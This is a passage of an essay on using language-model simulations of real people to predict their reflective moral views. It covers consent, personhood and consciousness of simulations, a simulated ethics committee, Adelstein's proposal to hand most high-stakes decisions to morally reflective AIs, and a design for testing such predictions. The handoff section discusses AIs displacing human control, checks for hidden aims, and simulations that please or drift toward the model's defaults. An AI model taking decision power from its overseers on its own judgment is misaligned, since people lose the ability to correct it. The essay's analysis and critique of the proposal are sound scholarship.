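Earp and colleagues want people to decide in advance whether to have a predictor, which information goes into it, and how much weight it gets relative to their family. Someone might, for example, exclude social media posts more than ten years old. If a patient never gave consent, they list four options: ask the family, use only public information, go ahead anyway, or do without a predictor. They took no position on these in 2024, but by 2026 they were recommending that hospitals begin only with explicit consent for each type of data, from the patient or a proxy.

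Someone who provides data for a simulation has agreed to very little of what might be done with the simulation. Clara might hand over her diaries so that one can be built, yet object to running it for the equivalent of a century, publishing its conclusion, or counting that conclusion as her vote. She can't foresee where a century of argument will lead even roughly, as she could foresee what a medical injection would involve, so a general agreement at the start can't be informed in the usual sense.

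A person who expects to resist uncomfortable truths might promise in advance to accept her simulation's conclusion. This gives her a reason to study the arguments before rejecting it. But she should be free to break the promise, just as a patient who can still make decisions may revoke a signed advance directive.

Unconscious patients can't change their minds, so the question of withdrawal hardly arises for them, but a living person who has been simulated may well change theirs. *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling* (Sim, Quek and colleagues, 2025) studies AI agents that would speak for people in planning their future care, and lists control over when an agent starts and stops among the main risks to address. Before the reflection begins, Clara's builder can delete her simulation. Afterwards she can still withdraw her name, but nobody can take back an argument that others have read, or easily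 remove its influence on simulations that have already responded to it.

Withdrawal can also distort the result. Suppose 600 of 1,000 simulations oppose using up the soil and 400 approve. If half of the 600 originals dislike their simulation's conclusion and withdraw, 300 remain opposed and 400 in favour, which reverses the majority. The organiser could set a deadline for withdrawal before anyone sees the conclusions. After that, people could still remove their names, and the organiser would publish how many had done so.

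### A simulation as a separate person

Nesov, who doubted that ordinary prediction preserves a person's values, also doubts that a language model can continue a real person's life. In his view, a model produces a generic person playing a role. Once models are capable enough, the character could become a person, but a new one who shares only some properties with the original. He thinks models mainly lack training that would let a character think clearly as one particular person, understand its own situation and plan its own learning.

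If he is right, Clara's simulation could reach a conclusion that has full authority over the simulation's own life but none over Clara's. Clara's consent also wouldn't settle what others may do to the simulation, just as a mother's consent doesn't settle what others may do to her adult daughter.

One objection is that Sherlock Holmes was only a character, not a person like Conan Doyle. Nesov answers that Holmes would become a person if a capable enough AI acted on Holmes's will. Someone could accept this and still think the person is the underlying model, playing Clara as an actor would. On either account, someone other than Clara deliberated.

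### Whether anyone is there to mistreat

In *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment*, Bradley and Saad (2025) argue that making an AI safe could mean mistreating it, if it can be wronged. Their main example is Emma, an imaginary brain emulation built from scans of thousands of volunteers. Her developers erase her memory after bad choices, trick her into thinking she has escaped, and keep resetting her to a state in which she believes she has just returned from a holiday. Bradley and Saad extend these concerns to advanced successors of today's language models. They don't think ethical treatment is impossible, but they would delay such systems until developers can solve these problems.

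To make simulated reflection more reliable, organisers would restart a simulation with the arguments in a different order, discard its memory of the previous run, and correct it when it drifts from the original person. Turchin's simulation worked best when it responded as if a friend were calling on a normal day. These methods are ordinary experimental controls if the simulation isn't conscious, but if it is, they involve deceiving it and repeatedly erasing its memory.

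There are good reasons to doubt that a language-model simulation has subjective experience. Earp and colleagues note that most people who write about language models think the models lack it. A model trained on human writing would produce moving descriptions of pain whether or not it felt any, so the descriptions are weak evidence that it does. The argument about replacing neurons one at a time doesn't show that the simulation has experiences either, because it applies to systems that keep the brain's organisation, which a language model doesn't. When a novelist imagines a grieving widow, any grief is the novelist's own, so one model writing a thousand characters need not contain a thousand beings that suffer.

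None of this proves that simulations have no experiences, and future ones may differ from today's in the ways Nesov describes. If a thousand simulations each reflect for the equivalent of a century, even a 1% chance that they have experiences like ours means an expected 1,000 years of somebody's confinement. If emulations are almost certainly conscious, the same amount of reflection would mean close to 100,000 expected years, so simulations would still have a large advantage.

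That advantage shrinks if deliberating well requires being someone. A reflector may need to know what suffering is like to judge how much it matters, or may need to care about a question to keep examining its answer for decades. The sceptic can reply that a system may be able to understand an argument about pain without being conscious. This seems plausible for predicting what Clara would conclude, since a prediction doesn't have to reproduce the experience behind her conclusion. It is harder to accept for making a decision, which seems to require someone to make it. Builders who add lasting memory, concerns and self-knowledge to make a simulation deliberate better would also be more likely to create someone other than Clara.

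## What can simulations do now, and how could they be tested for more?

If Clara only wants help with her own thinking, her simulation needs no authority and doesn't have to be right very often. If it raised twenty objections to her view about the soil and fifteen were useless, she would lose little. *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method* (Anthis, Liu and colleagues, 2025) recommends simulated people for pilot and exploratory studies for a similar reason. In those studies, finding an interesting possibility can matter more than avoiding false alarms.

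### Objections, rehearsals and drafts

The most useful objections are ones that Clara would take seriously. In the experiment by Jarrett and colleagues, one participant accepted a wealth tax but warned that rich people would leave if it was too severe. The larger fine-tuned model, writing for this participant, raised the same worry about the draft statement, while the smaller one simply approved the draft. But the participant had apparently already made the point in the written opinion given to the models, so the larger model may only have repeated it.

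Simulations can also help people rehearse interviews. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Inspectable LLM-Simulated Participants for Qualitative Interview Rehearsal*, had 21 researchers try out their interview questions on invented participants, and 17 then changed their plans. One noticed that none of the answers mentioned accountability and added a question about it. Another had never thought of interviewing people who avoid AI until the software suggested them. All 21 used the software, so some might have made the same changes just by rereading their plans.

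The researchers also saw risks that would apply to rehearsing a moral debate. The invented participants were so cooperative that weak questions seemed to work. Some worried that they would go into real interviews expecting the themes they had seen. One researcher ignored a surprising answer because it came from an AI.

A rehearsal may also miss what real people care about. According to *Beyond the Townhall*, a 2026 study of urban planning, a simulated audience can suggest likely questions, such as ones about cost, but nobody has shown that it covers the range of real preferences. *Too Open for Opinion?* (2025) recommends letting simulations answer in their own words, because they can then produce arguments that no fixed list contains. Jang and colleagues think simulated debates are better for collecting arguments than for representing a public.

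A simulation could also draft conclusions for Clara to accept, edit or reject, but she might accept anything that sounds sensible. The simulation's builder could test for this by mixing in a few drafts from other people's simulations. If Clara accepts half of those too, her approval of the rest is little evidence that they reflect her own views.

### A simulated ethics committee

In some debates, representing general moral positions matters more than representing particular people. *Simulating Ethics* (Zohny, 2025) presents ADEPT, a system in which language-model personas with set ethical outlooks act as a committee. A text file gives each persona a basic principle, typical questions, decision rules and arguments it must avoid. The personas make opening statements, answer one another and vote in a secret ballot, and the software records every step.

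In the test case, English hospitals had 32 ventilators for 58 patients. The committee could choose among four rules:

- **Reassessment:** favour the patients most likely to survive, check them every 48 hours, and move a ventilator if its user gets worse.
- **Lottery:** rank patients by prognosis, and settle a tie for the last ventilator by a lottery that favours health workers and people from deprived areas.
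- **No withdrawal:** never take a ventilator from someone it is still helping.
- **Essential workers:** use reassessment, but give these workers extra points.

Zohny ran two debates on OpenAI's o3 model and replaced two of the six personas for the second.

| Persona | Vote in debate 1 | Vote in debate 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Disability-rights advocate | Lottery | Lottery |
| Intensive-care nurse | Reassessment | Lottery |
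| Consequentialist | Reassessment | Lottery |
| Virtue ethicist | Lottery | No withdrawal |
| Catholic bioethicist | Lottery | – |
| Care ethicist | Lottery | – |
| Deontologist | – | No withdrawal |
| Legal adviser | – | Lottery |

The lottery won by four votes to two in both debates, but with different supporters. In the second debate, the legal adviser argued that no English authority supports removing a ventilator just to give it to someone else. The consequentialist, which had earlier calculated that reassessment would save six to nine more people, now also counted lawsuits, lost public trust and trauma among staff, and preferred the lottery. Zohny points out that nothing explains where the new figures came from.

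According to the paper's abstract, the new members changed the final positions of four continuing personas, but only three changed their votes. Those three changes could be due to chance, because Zohny ran each panel once and o3's answers vary from run to run. Running the first panel ten times would show how often the nurse's vote changes even with the same members. As Zohny suggests, the lottery may also have won twice because the underlying model favours it.

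These faults matter less to a real committee looking for arguments, because it can ask a lawyer whether the legal claim is right. It would also need to check the references, since the care ethicist cited studies inaccurately. The Uehiro Oxford Institute's *Press Replay on Ethics* presents ADEPT as a laboratory rather than an oracle, and raises the question of who decides whether a persona fairly represents its outlook. That question is easier to answer for a simulation of a living person such as Clara, who can say when it misrepresents her.

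### Handing decisions to reflective AIs

In June 2026 the research organisation Forethought published *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, a guest essay by the blogger Matthew Adelstein (writing as Bentham's Bulldog, 2026). He proposes that AIs that reason carefully about ethics, and change their values for good reasons, should eventually make most high-stakes decisions. His proposal would drop the imitation of individuals altogether.

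He expects such AIs to be more virtuous than people, more intelligent and much faster. People often ignore moral arguments even when they accept them. He thinks most people wouldn't care much if an AI told them that the suffering of wild animals matters enormously. A faithful simulation of such a person would be just as indifferent.

Before any handoff, Adelstein wants strong evidence that the AIs have no hidden aims, are good at philosophy, have stable preferences and have done well with smaller decisions, such as running a company. An early handoff should be reversible. He answers people who fear losing their say by arguing that most future minds will probably be digital and might otherwise have no say. Humans could also keep control of the solar system while AIs decide about the rest of space.

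In a sequel, *Can AI do philosophy?*, Matthew Adelstein, who writes as Bentham's Bulldog, gives perhaps a 60% chance that the world could in principle build AIs that answer the important moral questions correctly. One plan is for philosophers to grade AIs on their reasoning, and for the best AIs to then grade the next generation. Another, from Carl Shulman, is to train AIs with different rules of reasoning, find out which rules work best on questions with checkable answers, and trust those rules on ethics. Adelstein accepts that either plan could fail, and Fin Moorhouse, who hosted him on Forethought's podcast, doubts that repeatedly having AIs grade other AIs would work well enough.

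Adelstein compares keeping humans in charge to giving an amateur a veto over Magnus Carlsen's chess moves. A chess game's result shows who was right, but in ethics people would need some other way to establish that the AI's judgment was better before setting aside their own. Good reasoning might also lead both people and AIs to favour their own interests and cooperate only with the powerful. People who had given up their power would then lose out, however good the AIs' philosophy was.

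The proposal still depends partly on people's views. If there are no moral facts, Adelstein wants the AIs to act like a parliament of the theories that people would hold after ideal reflection. If half of humanity would end up wanting the greatest total welfare, that theory would get half the seats. Somebody would then have to predict where people's reflection leads, which is the job proposed for simulations. According to the sequel, facts about what people would care about in other circumstances are verifiable, but this is true only when the reflection is short enough for somebody to finish.

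Simulations may not stay closely linked to real people either. If Clara's simulation drifts to its model's default opinions, it is already a reflective AI labeled with her name, and Adelstein's plan at least makes clear who does the thinking. The best reason to keep the link for now is that Clara can test her simulation's prediction by studying the question herself.

### A test lasting a month, then a year

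Anthis and colleagues list five problems that simulations must overcome: too little variety, systematic errors about particular groups, a tendency to please, humanlike answers produced by processes unlike a human's, and failure in unfamiliar situations. They urge researchers to register predictions before collecting human answers, ideally alongside forecasts by human experts. As of 2025, they had not seen anyone do this.

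Bafna, MacComas and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?*, have since done the first part. They registered GPT-4.1's predictions for 22 new questions before a survey of the Baltimore area began. The simulations ranked the questions by average answer in roughly the right order (a rank correlation of 0.71, against about 0.2 for two simple statistical methods). The simulations failed to predict which questions would divide conservatives from liberals (0.08). However, when the human respondents were randomly split in half, the two halves' rankings of the questions by this divide correlated at only 0.35, so much of the human ranking was noise.

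That study predicted averages, not how anyone's opinion would change. *A Persona-based Rate Action Index* (2026) simulates each member of the US Federal Reserve's rate-setting committee and checks the combined result against actual decisions, but the combined result can be right even when the simulations of several members are wrong. For moral reflection, researchers would need to record a separate prediction for each person and keep it sealed until the outcome is known.

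Researchers could interview volunteers at length, then choose a moral question that appears nowhere in the interviews or other records. Before studying the question, each volunteer rates a statement about it from 0 to 100. The simulation gets this rating but no other information about the volunteer's view of the topic. The researchers then freeze the simulation by fixing the model, the personal record, the prompts, the number of runs and the rule for combining them. They should also keep their own copy of the model's weights.

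Each simulation works through a reading list and predicts its volunteer's final rating and main reason. An outside body holds the predictions and keeps them from the volunteers, who then study the same readings for a month. They must not discuss the readings with a chatbot that runs on the same model, because it could steer them toward the predicted conclusions. At the end they rate the statement again, pick their main reason from options written in advance, and explain it in their own words in case none of the options fits.

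| Comparison | What it would reveal |
|---|---|
| Predict no change | Whether the simulation scores well only because most people keep their views |
| Add the average change from an earlier pilot group | Whether it knows only how the arguments affect people in general |
| Simulation from demographics only | Whether it relies on a stereotype |
| Same model with the first rating but no personal record | Whether it is giving the model's own opinion |
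| Forecasts by friends and experts | Whether a human could do as well |
| Second group that answers twice without studying | How much views change anyway |

Comparing a simulation with a prediction of no effect can change how well it appears to perform. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *What Does Matching a Human Intervention Effect Establish?*, re-examined GPT-4's predictions for 156 effects in survey experiments. GPT-4 came close enough to the human result to pass on 58 of them, but a prediction of no effect would also have passed on 42 of those. The other 16 suggest real skill, since a simulation that ignored the treatments would be expected to pass on fewer than two effects where a prediction of no effect fails. *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?* (2026) reports forecasts that were more accurate than both a prediction of no effect and the average effect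 in other papers, though for economic programmes rather than moral arguments.

Human forecasters are also hard to beat. Anthis and colleagues cite an analysis in which GPT-4 predicted 91% of the variation in experimental effects, after adjusting for measurement error, and ordinary people predicted 84%. They note that the analysis didn't report how well GPT-4 predicted the effects that people found hard to predict. For the same reason, researchers testing simulations of reflection should report results separately for the volunteers who changed their minds.

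If a simulation passes after a month, the researchers could repeat the test over a year with a new question, letting volunteers choose what to read and asking them to log it. They would seal the simulation's predictions for several dates to see whether the error grows. Afterwards, they could run the frozen simulation again with each person's log. If its predictions were much better, it would have failed mainly because it didn't know what the person would read. If they were still poor, it probably doesn't respond to the same material in the way the person does.

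### An example with invented numbers

Suppose two builders each simulate the same six people considering the statement "Humanity should reduce the suffering of wild animals" for a month. The numbers here are invented.

| Person | First rating | Final rating | Simulation A | Simulation B | Model without personal record |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clara | 30 | 70 | 55 | 50 | 55 |
| Dan | 40 | 40 | 45 | 50 | 50 |
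| Eva | 60 | 30 | 45 | 60 | 60 |
| Farid | 50 | 80 | 70 | 65 | 65 |
| Grace | 70 | 70 | 65 | 65 | 60 |
| Hugo | 20 | 40 | 30 | 50 | 50 |
| Average error | – | – | 10 | 15 | 15 |
| Main reasons predicted correctly | – | – | 4 | 2 | 2 |

Predicting no change gives an average error of 20 points. Adding the pilot group's average change of 10 points to everyone's first rating gives the same error. Simulations based on demographics have an average error of 14 points. When the volunteers rate the statement again a week later, their new ratings differ from their final ratings by an average of 5 points, which is the retest benchmark.

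The researchers decided beforehand that a simulation passes if its error is at least 3 points below that of the best comparison and it correctly identifies the main reason for more people than the model without a personal record does. A passes, with an error of 10 against 14 for the best comparison, and main reasons identified for four people against two. B fails, although it would have looked successful if the researchers had compared it only with a prediction of no change. Adding personal records did not improve the model's predictions in B. Eva is the most informative case, because the arguments moved her in the opposite direction from most people, and only A predicted this.

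Six people are far too few for a real test. If the difference in error between a simulation and a comparison varies from person to person with a standard deviation of 15 points, a test needs about (2.8 × 15/3)² = 196 people to have an 80% chance of detecting an average advantage of 3 points. A year-long test would have to start with more, because some participants would drop out or provide unusable data. In the nine-month American panel that Zhang and Ma used, 1,177 of the 1,797 original participants met the quality criteria and completed at least half of the 16 waves. At that rate, researchers would need to recruit about 300 people.

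### What a pass would leave open

Even in a year-long test, volunteers would mostly read arguments that other people had already written, and the model may have learned many of them in training. Fifty years into a long reflection, the questions would come from the reflection's own earlier conclusions. The simulations would also be answering one another, whereas the test compares each one with a living person.

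The test could miss a slow drift. Suppose Clara's considered view is 30 points from the model's default opinion, and her simulation's view moves 0.1% of the remaining distance toward that default each month. After a year it would have moved about a third of a point, too little for a test with 200 people to detect. After three centuries, about 3% of the original distance would remain.

Researchers could seal a model's predictions today and check them in twenty years, which would cover a good part of an adult life. By then, though, hardly anyone would still use that model, and researchers would have to test its successors separately.
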